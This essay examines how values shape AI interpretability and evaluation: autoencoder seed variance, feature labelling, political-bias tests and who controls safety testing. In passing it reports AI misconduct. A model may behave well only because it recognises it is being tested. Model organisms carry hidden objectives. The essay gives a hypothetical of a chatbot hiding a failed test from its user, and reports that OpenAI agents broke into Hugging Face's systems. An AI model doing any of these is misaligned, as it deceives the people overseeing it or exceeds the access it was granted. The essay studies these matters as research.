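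Their argument needs a further premise, which is often true, that the right precision depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose an account of a chatbot correctly predicts whether it will refuse 99% of the time. That may satisfy a curious researcher, but the account is still wrong about 10,000 of every million requests. If a company cites it as evidence that the chatbot is safe, whether that error rate is tolerable depends on what happens in those cases. This is Rudner's argument about accepting hypotheses, applied to explanations. Moral values are relevant because people could be hurt if the explanation is wrong, so they may never be relevant to an explanation of how a small network does arithmetic.

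Ayonrinde and Jaburi also point out that many researchers in the field hope to make AI safer, and that this hope affects which results they find interesting and how much evidence they demand. Defenders of the value-free ideal can accept the first effect, but the second challenges their view.

In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call a property of an explanation a *virtue* if it makes the explanation more likely to be true, and a *value* if researchers merely prize it. One virtue is being hard to vary, meaning that nobody can adjust the explanation to fit awkward new data without making it less accurate or more complicated. They want researchers to align their values with the virtues. That advice would make little sense if the standards for a good explanation were only moral preferences.

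### Dictionaries that differ by chance

Sometimes a finding depends on an arbitrary choice. A sparse autoencoder begins training with random numbers, which depend on a starting value called a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of a small language model, with the same text in the same order, and changed only the seed. They matched the two sets of features as closely as they could and counted a pair as shared if its similarity was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. Only 42% of the features were shared. For a larger autoencoder trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

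Training more autoencoders did not quickly solve the problem. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched features seemed meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in a second autoencoder, with a similarity of only 0.10, was active on characters inside longer words. Someone who had trained only the second autoencoder might never have found the first feature.

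Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a network's activity rather than a complete list of the features the network "truly" uses. Their results depend on the kind of autoencoder, since those trained with the standard penalty overlapped more than those using TopK.

More recent work makes the disagreement look less serious. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared either in nearly all runs or in almost none. The team then compared removing stable features from the description with removing unstable ones, taking out four times as many unstable features because they are active less often. Removing the stable features did far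 more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions.

Although the unstable features differed individually across runs, together they covered much the same region of the space of possible activations. Similarly, two surveyors can record different numbers for the same field if one measures north and east and the other measures along the fences. Gerasimov and colleagues think much of the dependence on seeds is of this kind.

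The experiment measured a feature's importance by its average effect on ordinary text. A feature active only when somebody asks about nerve gas would hardly change that average, but it might be the one a safety team most wants to find. So the result is good evidence that stable features account for most of the network's behaviour on ordinary text, but weaker evidence that a safety team can ignore the others.

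A researcher who uses the first random seed available is not making a moral or political judgement, just as the scientist in Betz's example is not making one when he settles a choice by rolling a die. The variation across seeds is evidence of *underdetermination*, which means that the evidence fits more than one conclusion. Underdetermination would allow values to influence the published result if a researcher trained several dictionaries and published the one that made a model look safest.

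Underdetermination also affects explanations of whole computations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report a case in which two teams studied how a model performed the same algorithmic task, and each produced an apparently sound explanation. The mechanisms they proposed were incompatible, so at least one explanation must have been wrong or incomplete. Such a disagreement can arise even between teams with the same moral values.

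### Experts judging the same features

Even with a single dictionary, people disagree about what its features mean. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built software for checking the descriptions that language models write for features. Three interpretability researchers used it on 16,384 features from Google's Gemma 2 9B. Depending on the researcher, between 45% and 51% of the features were classified as well explained. But each researcher gave a final label by hand to only about a hundred features, and a program extrapolated from those to the rest, not very accurately.

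The experts' hand labels are better evidence. Agreement between the experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. They differed mainly in how strict they were. One expert saw a loose but real pattern that the description captured where another saw a feature that was active on unrelated text.

Experts set a threshold when they decide how strictly to judge a feature's label, and whether this involves a moral judgement depends on how people will use the label. If a company plans to use the feature as an alarm for dangerous behaviour, a lenient expert may approve an alarm that goes off at random, while a strict one may reject an imperfect alarm that would have caught some of that behaviour. The choice matters much less if the label is only going into a catalogue.

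The experts' labels also differed because they read the material in different orders. One expert read the machine-written descriptions before the text. For one feature, the suggested theme was "missing", and the expert found few matches and marked the description as needing revision. On a second look, the expert noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and decided that the description had been right. This expert reversed three labels for the same reason, while the two who read the text first did not have this problem. Kim and colleagues recommend that software make people look at the evidence before the suggested answer, which is a sensible remedy for a problem unrelated to values.

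### Calling a feature "deception"

Labels cause more trouble when they are words such as "deception", "manipulation" or "bias". Like "unsafe", these words express thick concepts, which describe something and also imply that it is bad. Suppose a feature is active when a chatbot bluffs in a card game, writes dialogue for a swindler, helps to plan a surprise party and hides a failed test from its user. Labelling this feature "deception" makes all four cases sound like misconduct, though only the last would worry most people. The label "withholding information" would instead make the hidden test failure sound harmless.

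The label is also ambiguous about whose deception it refers to. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) criticise researchers for using "feature" both for something inside the model and for the thing in the world that it represents. A "deception" feature may represent deception in the text the model is reading, even if the model isn't deceiving anyone. Williams and colleagues add that researchers need to settle what deception is, and whether a language model has the mental states it requires, before they can claim to have detected it.

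Automatic scores for labels don't resolve this. They usually measure how well a label predicts which passages will activate the feature, and a label can do that well without describing how the feature affects the model's output. Language models have even produced plausible labels for features from untrained networks with random weights.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which judging a model to be biased can depend on how researchers label a neuron. A model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish has to give the doctor a gender. It chooses the masculine "el doctor", and researchers find a neuron that causes this choice. Suppose that in all the text they have studied, every doctor is male and every male person is a doctor. The neuron could then represent either "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor",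 the model is inferring gender from a profession, and many people would call it biased. If it represents "male", the neuron is innocently passing on the person's gender.

Here the researchers can find out which name is right by testing sentences that have only one of the two properties, such as ones about female doctors or male nurses. The result would be the same whether or not they object to gender stereotypes. They would still have to decide whether it is wrong for a translator to assume that a doctor is a man when the grammar requires a gender and the text doesn't specify one.

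### Explanations that can turn out wrong

The doctor example supports a broader reply from realists, who hold that there are facts about how a network works and that good explanations describe them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are realists in this sense, even though they call explanations value-laden. They call an explanation *faithful* if its steps match the steps inside the network. Matching the network's final answers isn't enough, because two quite different procedures can produce the same answers.

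A network can also work in a way that nobody expected. Researchers trained a small network to do addition in which the numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock. The network learned to do this with a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves, rather than by adding and carrying as a person might. According to Sharkey and colleagues, researchers recognised this only in retrospect. The result is hard to attribute to the researchers' purposes, since they weren't looking for a Fourier transform.

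Interventions give realists their best argument, because they can refute an explanation. If switching off the supposed "refusal" feature has no effect on refusals, the explanation is in trouble whatever its author hoped for. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out how much different kinds of evidence can establish, using refusals as their example:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
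|---|---|---|
| Activity in a layer goes together with refusals | People can predict refusals from that layer | Whether the layer helps to cause them |
| Changing the activity changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusals under the conditions tested | Whether this is the main mechanism, and whether it works against new tricks |
| For one dangerous request that the model answered, a certain change would have led to a refusal | The change would have worked for that request | Whether it would work for others |

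Joshi and colleagues think that researchers often present evidence of the first kind as if it supported claims of the second or third. For example, a sparse autoencoder finds a sparse description that reconstructs the activations well, but this doesn't show that the description is the only one or that the model uses it. The table doesn't depend on whether anyone approves of refusals, and a company's chief executive and one of its critics could both use it to check the company's claims.

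Lee and colleagues want interpretability to become a form of evaluation in its own right, able to find faulty reasoning behind a correct answer. They say its claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and acknowledge that much current work doesn't meet these conditions. Changing a feature often affects several behaviours at once, and the same change may work for one request but not for a similar one. In one study they cite, a "refusal" feature found in chat conversations didn't carry over to ordinary web text.

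Interpretability tools have a mixed record on prediction too. Barez and colleagues report a 2026 study in which AI agents tried to predict how a model would behave if its circumstances were different. Tools that read the model's activations gave the agents no advantage over reading its transcripts alone. This is disappointing for anyone who hopes to foresee failures from a model's internals, although improved tools might do better.

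Realists can also point to structures that recur in separately trained networks. Similar attention patterns and circuits appear in models of different sizes, which would be surprising if researchers were just projecting their own ideas onto the networks. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak claim, that networks learn similar procedures, from a strong claim, that they also encode information in the same way. They find good support for the weak claim but consider the evidence for the strong one fragile.

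None of this requires a single correct way to divide up a network. Williams and colleagues compare the problem to biology, where one scientist studies organs and another studies the molecules inside a cell. Which level matters most depends on the scientist's goal, but a claim about the heart can still be false. This pluralism fits the evidence better than the view that there is one true dictionary or the view that all dictionaries are equally good.

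### Testing the tools on planted behaviour

To find out whether a tool works, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. They create these by training *model organisms*, which are models with a planted behaviour. In a 2025 exercise, teams that didn't know what had been planted in a model discovered its hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders among other tools.

Success of this kind may depend heavily on how the behaviour was planted. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in discussions of the military. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They also made "student" models, which learned a quirk by imitating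 the answers of a model that had it.

The models behaved alike, but some were harder to interpret than others. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On average, it led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time for the directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time for students of those models. Sparse autoencoders produced so little useful signal that the team left them out of its main results. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, although the team tested this only with the cake quirk.

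Whoever builds the test makes these choices. They don't show that two researchers would interpret the same model differently, and the three quirks may be a poor guide to how a large model would conceal something serious. But a company that tested its tools only on easy model organisms would overestimate the tools, and might then take a clean result on a real model as evidence that nothing was hidden. Szablewski and colleagues recommend a technical remedy, which is to test each tool on models made in many different ways.

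The tools generally worked better when they could compare a model with the original version that lacked the quirk. Researchers often lack such a version of a real model, because nobody knows when an unwanted behaviour appeared in training.

### Internal evidence in a system card

Developers have begun to use such evidence to judge whether their models are safe. Anthropic reported in its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model often recognised when it was being tested. This raised the concern that it behaved well in safety tests because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers looked for internal activity associated with recognising artificial situations and suppressed it during some of the tests. The model then misbehaved more in some cases, but Anthropic reported that it still compared well with its predecessors.

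This is evidence of the second kind in the table above, because the researchers changed something inside the model and measured the effect on its behaviour in a particular set of tests. They did not need a complete account of how the model recognises a test, and the experiment couldn't provide one. They may not have suppressed all the activity involved in that recognition. Suppressing activity can also disrupt a model in other ways, so an increase in misbehaviour isn't conclusive evidence that the model had been behaving well because it recognised the tests.

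The standard of understanding was therefore modest and practical. Anthropic used the experiment to check its behavioural tests, which remained the main evidence. This was a reasonable use of an imperfect tool, because even a partial intervention could have shown if the model behaved far worse once it stopped recognising tests.

Comparing the new model with earlier ones required a different sort of judgement. The comparison gives a buyer who already uses an earlier model a reason to switch, but it doesn't establish that either model is safe enough. Someone who thought the earlier models too dangerous to release could accept every measurement in the experiment and still object to releasing the new one.

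## Testing models for political bias

When developers test a chatbot for political bias, the subject of the test is itself political, whereas critics of the tests described so far had to look for political judgements in the method. Developers can't measure bias until they have decided what a neutral answer would be.

People have at least four ideas of what a politically neutral chatbot would do. It might refuse to take sides. It might treat mirror-image requests alike, so that someone who wants an essay against gun control gets as good an essay as someone who wants one in favour. It might give answers that match public opinion. Or it might follow the evidence, even if that pleases one party more than the other.

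Suppose a user asks whether their city should cap rents, most residents want a cap, and most research finds that caps help current tenants but reduce the number of rental homes. A chatbot that reports these findings and leaves the decision to the user follows the evidence and takes no side, but doesn't match public opinion. If it recommends the cap because most residents want one, it matches public opinion but takes a side. If it presents three arguments for each side as equally well supported, it takes no side but misreports the research. If it advises against the cap, it takes a side and goes beyond the evidence, because research can't show how much the security of current tenants matters compared with homes for future ones.

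None of these answers shows whether the chatbot treats mirror-image requests alike. To find out, a tester has to ask for, say, one leaflet supporting the cap and another opposing it. A chatbot that wrote both equally well would pass this test, even if the first leaflet left out the research on supply.

Testers also have to define what it means to match public opinion. They have to choose between the city's opinion and the country's. If 60% of the city wants the cap, they also have to decide whether a chatbot there should support it every time or 60% of the time.

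### Political questionnaires

The simplest test is to give a chatbot a questionnaire written for people. Researchers have often used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". For each one, the respondent chooses "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Weighted sums of the answers give two scores, one from left to right on economics and one from libertarian to authoritarian on social questions.

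*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 earlier studies that had given the Political Compass Test to language models. Ten of them had used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four options. When Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the statements and options without that instruction, four never gave a usable answer, and even the most compliant model gave no usable answer about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100 unusable answers, 95 stressed that the model couldn't express an opinion and 63 gave arguments for both sides. These were good answers by the first idea of neutrality, but the test has no way to score them.

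The team then tried increasingly forceful instructions, the strongest of which said that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die unless the model chose an answer. GPT-4 still hardly ever complied. GPT-3.5 usually did, but its position depended on the wording. It scored −1.5 on economics and −1.9 on social questions when asked how it "perceives" each statement, but −3.2 and −4.4 when asked to "state" its opinion. Negative scores mean left on economics and libertarian on social questions. The gap between the two positions is wider than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart before the 2020 election.

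In the last experiment, two of the models were asked to write something closer to ordinary use, such as a blog post or an opinion piece, that took a clear stance on the statement. GPT-3.5 reversed its usual answer on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral 7B did so on 23. On economics, about two thirds of the reversals were to the right. But every reversal was from agreement to disagreement, so the models may have disagreed more because they were writing at length. A general habit of disagreeing would look like a move to the right on statements that express a left-wing view.

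These models are now old, and Röttger and colleagues thought that later ones might be more stable. Researchers still use the questionnaire, and *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it by citing David Rozado's 2024 finding that models lean in the same political direction across different questionnaires. This finding answers the worry that the results are peculiar to one questionnaire, and it fits the earlier experiments, in which both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart however the question began. It doesn't answer the objection about essays, because agreement between questionnaires doesn't show how models respond outside them. *Political Ideology Shifts* accepts this limit and presents its results as positions on the questionnaire, not as evidence of how models reason about politics when their answers are unrestricted.

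### OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests

Two developers have since published tests that use open-ended answers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) covers 100 topics from American party platforms and cultural disputes, with five questions on each, ranging from "liberal charged" through neutral to "conservative charged". On immigration, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The conservative charged question says that the country "is being invaded" and asks why the army isn't at the border. By the test's standard, a user's slant may change the tone of an answer but shouldn't change its facts, reasoning or coverage.

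Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of mirror-image requests. One request might be for a persuasive essay supporting one party's health policy, and the other for a persuasive essay supporting the other party's. A grader reads both answers together and judges whether they are equally detailed, engaged and well supported. Three paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would earn a low score.

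| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500, on 100 topics | 1,350 pairs, on 150 topics |
| Grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| What lowers the main score | Dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving political opinions as the model's own, one-sided coverage, refusing without good reason | Helping one side more than the other |
| Scale | 0 to 1, lower is better | 0% to 100%, higher is better |
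| Results | o3 0.138 and GPT-4o 0.107 at worst; GPT-5 models about 30% lower than earlier ones | Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89%, Llama 4 66% |

The scores can't be converted into each other, because the tests are based on different ideas of neutrality. A chatbot that wrote equally fiery speeches for both parties could do well on even-handedness, Anthropic's main measure, but OpenAI's grader might mark it down for amplifying the user's views. Anthropic separately reports how often a model acknowledges opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged them in 46% of answers and Grok 4 in 34%, although their even-handedness scores were almost the same.

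Neither main score measures how well an answer reflects the evidence. OpenAI's comes closer because it penalises one-sided coverage only where several legitimate views exist, but someone must decide which views are legitimate. Anthropic's paired prompts include requests for the research behind a position. If a tester asked for research in favour of rent caps and then for research against them, an accurate chatbot would find more for one side, and a grader looking for equally strong evidence might call this bias. Anthropic lists factual accuracy among its aims for Claude, but accurate answers could lower a model's even-handedness score.

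OpenAI's best-known figure is that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use show signs of political bias. The company acknowledges that most of ChatGPT's answers have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in a thousand were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 10% of the political ones. The figure is therefore a much better measure of how rarely users encounter political bias than of how ChatGPT handles politics.

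OpenAI found that charged liberal prompts made its models less objective than charged conservative ones did. This shows an asymmetry in the models only if the two sets of prompts were equally charged, which is hard to measure.

In each test, the developer's own model does the grading, and both tests deal mainly with American politics. Edwards's more basic objection, in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* (2025), is that OpenAI never says what it means by bias. The company would presumably point to its five kinds of fault. These define what the grader should penalise, but they don't explain why those faults, weighed in that way, amount to political bias. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias and that other measures might give quite different results.

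The comparison between companies is also uneven. Anthropic tested Claude with its usual *system prompt* (the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts), which in Claude's case included being even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can have an appreciable effect. This difference may explain part of GPT-5's lower score, but not the whole ranking, since Gemini came first without a system prompt and Llama 4 came last with one.

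Anthropic has continued to test its models for political bias. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that they perform much like earlier Anthropic models on bias and integrity.

### Neutrality as a condition of sale

Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published its test while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". In July 2025 President Trump had signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. In December Vought (2025), the director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued the detailed guidance in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*.

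The order has two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

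Truth-seeking is close to following the evidence, and ideological neutrality is close to refusing to take sides. The two can conflict, for instance if an accurate account of rent caps sounded like one party's campaign. The guidance gives agencies some room to decide which matters more. For a tool that summarises cyberattacks, for example, it suggests that truth-seeking will probably be more relevant.

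Agencies must write both principles into new contracts and, where practicable, into existing ones. Vendors show compliance mainly through documents. At a minimum, the agency must ask for the developer's rules on acceptable use, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. It may also ask for the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as tests using pairs of political prompts. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it.

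The guidance doesn't name a test that models must pass or a score they must reach. Two agencies with different ideas of neutrality could therefore read the same documents and reach opposite conclusions. Hickok (2026) objects that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny. A fixed test would be easier to enforce, but the government would have to choose one official definition of political neutrality, and developers would train their models to satisfy it.

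A chatbot could acquire a political lean that nobody intended, as SigLIP apparently did in Boisnard's study of artworks. Such a lean wouldn't break the rule against intentionally building in partisan judgements, though it might break the broader requirement to be neutral. Testing a model's answers also can't prove that a lean was intended, because that would require evidence about the developer.

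Critics can also question the order's choice of examples. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), the order lists "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among the ideological biases it aims to exclude. Supporters of the order regard such programmes as a partisan agenda that developers have imposed on users, but people who regard them as ordinary fairness will see the order itself as partisan. The two groups could disagree about this even if both accepted every measurement in OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests.

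### Testing Chinese models for state narratives

The US government has also run its own tests of political content in models. In September 2025 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models. CAISI called this a possible risk to consumers and national security. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the evaluation as a whole showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

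CAISI's score is the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model goes along with when answering a set of questions. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek V3.1 scored 12% in Chinese and 5% in English, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. "Four times as many" fairly describes a gap like the one in Chinese, but for someone who uses V3.1 in English the difference is two or three percentage points.

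Some behaviour that could be called political bias counts as safety under Chinese rules. Under measures in force since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites people to subvert state power. In 2024 a Chinese standards committee set a test in which a model should refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and at most 5% of a sample it should answer. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) cites a July 2026 report which found that the country's technical standards increasingly include political requirements and treat departures from the party's approved account as a "content security" risk. When HRIC asked Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, what happened in China on 4 June 1989, the model avoided answering.

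A model can therefore pass the Chinese test with answers that count against it in the American one. The army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989 is well documented, so a model that avoids a question about it fails to report the evidence, even if it could appear to be refusing to take sides. OpenAI's grader would presumably mark such an answer as an unjustified refusal.

The main objection to CAISI's test is that it looks for only one government's narratives. A 2% score means that an American model rarely repeats Beijing's talking points, but it doesn't measure whether the model is neutral about American foreign policy. CAISI also decides which claims count as narratives and which narratives are misleading, and it belongs to a government that competes with China and wants to sell American AI. These are good reasons for other people to check the questions, but they don't make a false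 answer about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown correct.

The American order and the Chinese rules differ in more than their slogans. The order governs what federal agencies buy and lets users ask for partisan answers, while the Chinese rules govern what companies may offer to the public. But both make a government the judge of acceptable political content. The American guidance also suggests that agencies ask vendors about any changes they made to comply with another government's regulations, which would include China's.

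CAISI may have stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship. Its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers only ability and cost. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick about reports that CAISI had stopped publishing these findings. He asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship.

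### Changing the grader, the language or the definition

Anthropic checked its results by replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 as the grader. The two models agreed on 92% of the judgements about even-handedness, more than the 85% agreement among human graders in a similar exercise. This makes it unlikely that Claude's good scores come just from Claude favouring itself, but two models can agree because they make the same mistakes. The correlation between the two graders' overall scores for the models was also weaker for acknowledging opposing views (0.76) than for even-handedness (0.86).

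Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the largest disagreement about even-handedness concerned Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama 4's score of 66% therefore depends partly on whether a polite non-answer counts as equal treatment. The order of the top four models deserves even less weight, because only three points separate them and Anthropic treats them as similar.

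Changing the language of the question can affect the result more than changing the grader. In a later CAISI evaluation, Kimi K2 Thinking went along with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions by then, so these figures can't be compared with those for DeepSeek V3.1. By contrast, *Controlling information in the age of AI*, which used over 100 prompts on about 30 topics, reports that three Chinese chatbots gave almost the same answers in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. Both results may be right, because the studies tested different models with different questions, and a company can add filters to a chatbot that aren't part of the underlying model.

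Language also affects answers in ways that Chinese rules can't fully explain. CEPA, an American think tank, describes an audit in which DeepSeek gave largely accurate answers about the war in Ukraine in English and Ukrainian but repeated Kremlin talking points in several Russian answers. The audit had only seven questions, so it can't show how common this is. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. One likely cause is that models learn from whatever text exists in each language, including state media. If so, part of a Chinese model's score in Chinese may have little to do with its developer's wishes. That part is probably small in CAISI's test, since the American models scored so low.

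The developer's country is also an imperfect guide to a model's political bias. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A model that other developers created from it answered that the evidence shows China held Uyghurs in such facilities. A buyer who wants to avoid censorship would learn more from testing the model itself than from finding out where the original was developed.

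The finding that American models lean left has the most varied support. Researchers have found this slant both with questionnaires and by having ordinary users judge models' answers. Harrison (2025) reports that in the user study, by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors, both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant on contentious topics. Two such different methods are unlikely to share the same flaw, so the direction of the slant in those models seems fairly secure, though its size isn't. Neither method can show how much of the slant departs from the evidence. Users might also see a slant in an accurate answer about rent caps if the research favoured one party's position.

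## Who runs the tests and what authority the results carry

Outsiders could criticise OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of political bias, but they had no say in the topics, the definition of bias or the decision to publish. Safety tests raise the same problem with more at stake. Before a score leads to a decision, somebody has to pay the tester, give the tester access to the model, decide what to publish and interpret the score. The company that built the model often controls several of these steps.

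### Tests that pass for standards

*AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) argues that AI evaluations borrow authority from technical standards, the published procedures that govern things like food safety and medical devices. Most of these standards are voluntary, and people accept them partly because experts wrote them and partly because those affected could object. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, has strict voting procedures, rules for balancing the interests represented, and policies for handling opposing views.

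In some fields, people agree on a standard and then test whether a product meets it. In AI, the test tends to come first. Nobody has agreed on a standard for how a chatbot should treat a distressed teenager, for instance, but people can mistake a good benchmark score for compliance with one. New benchmarks also keep appearing, with little agreement about which suits which purpose, so a company can choose the ones on which its systems score well.

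Abdu and Jacobs call this confusion the "standards metaphor" and think it shifts authority in two ways. Decisions that a regulator might have made become matters of testing, and experts in civil rights, privacy or consumer protection lose influence to experts in AI. A company that publishes a child safety test starts to look like an authority on child safety, even if it employs no one who has worked with children.

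*Can AI Standards Have Politics?* (Solow-Niederman, 2023) uses examples from the European Union, China and the United States to argue that standards are neither objective nor neutral, because the people who write them have political and economic incentives. This is awkward for governments because a standard's usefulness depends largely on people accepting it as the single best way to do something, and they may stop accepting it once they notice the choices behind it. Abdu and Jacobs therefore don't think that making evaluations more like standards would be enough. They want policymakers to agree on goals before anyone picks a test, and to give the public interest a place in that process.

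Abdu and Jacobs base their argument mostly on what companies and governments have written. Some of this evidence is striking, such as ARC Prize's description of benchmarks as "both technical tools and diplomatic levers". Other parts can be read differently. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was in its infancy and needed funding. Abdu and Jacobs interpret this as a case for delaying regulation, but in the passage they quote, he says that funding measurement would make "rigorous standards meaningful", which sounds at least as much like a case for preparing to regulate.

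Evidence that companies talk this way also doesn't show that officials have deferred to them. To find out, someone would have to follow evaluations through companies and agencies, and Luitse and Schjøtt Hansen (2025) point out in *The Politics of Machine-Learning Evaluation* that scholars have given this little attention. They propose studying the standardised systems that organisations use to validate models, how evaluation methods spread, and what people actually do when they evaluate. Their paper sets out a research agenda illustrated with fieldwork, so it doesn't yet supply that evidence.

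European law offers a more concrete example of authority moving to companies. The EU's AI Act relies on technical standards to specify how providers should check high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or public benefits, but most categories don't have these standards yet. Without them, according to Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, the provider's own documentation tends to define what the law means in practice, and the first legal cases will probably refer back to it. Companies gain this influence because public bodies haven't finished their work, regardless of which metaphors people use.

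### What developers know

Developers can answer that they test their own models because nobody else is able to. They have the unreleased versions, the training data and the staff who know how a model tends to fail. Mueller and Yoo (2025) defend private governance on related grounds. They call voluntary standards a "second-best" solution where ideal regulation is unattainable, and argue that such standards do better than traditional regulation on criteria including expertise, participation and adaptability. But they mean standards that many parties develop in an open process, so their defence doesn't cover a benchmark that one company wrote alone. On that point they are closer to Abdu and Jacobs than they first appear.

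Rules that don't rely on measuring behaviour can also be more arbitrary than rules that do. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold is easy to check, but a model just below it could be more dangerous than one just above it. To correct such mistakes, officials need tests of what models do.

A test can also be useful without a consensus supporting it. Manufacturers changed their cars to pass the American insurers' front-corner crash test, although no law required them to. But the insurers had an interest in finding weak cars because they pay for injuries, whereas a developer that tests its own chatbot gains from a good score.

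Another difficulty for Abdu and Jacobs is that people can't always agree on a standard before they know how to measure anything. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make structured safety claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. Cotra works at METR but wrote the piece in a personal capacity. She thinks standards can't develop if they have to rest on judgements nobody else can inspect, and she doesn't conclude that the public should trust the experts in the meantime.

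Developers have a good claim to take part in the measuring, and Abdu and Jacobs say that governance by evaluation isn't the problem. However, knowing how to run a model doesn't qualify anyone to decide which harms count or how much risk is acceptable. Draelos and colleagues needed physicians rather than engineers to judge which medical answers were unsafe, but physicians have no special authority to decide how many unsafe answers a country should tolerate.

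### Who pays and who gets in

In September 2026 Amodei pledged to embed outside evaluators in Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught that problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in making this argument, since it hoped to become an embedded evaluator, but the reasoning is sound because someone who sees only the released model can't test what an earlier version did inside the company.

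An evaluator who depends on the developer for money has an incentive to judge its models leniently. METR reduces this problem by relying on donations. It has accepted no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use significant free access to the companies' models, which a company could stop providing. Not every evaluator will find enough donors. "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" asked Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

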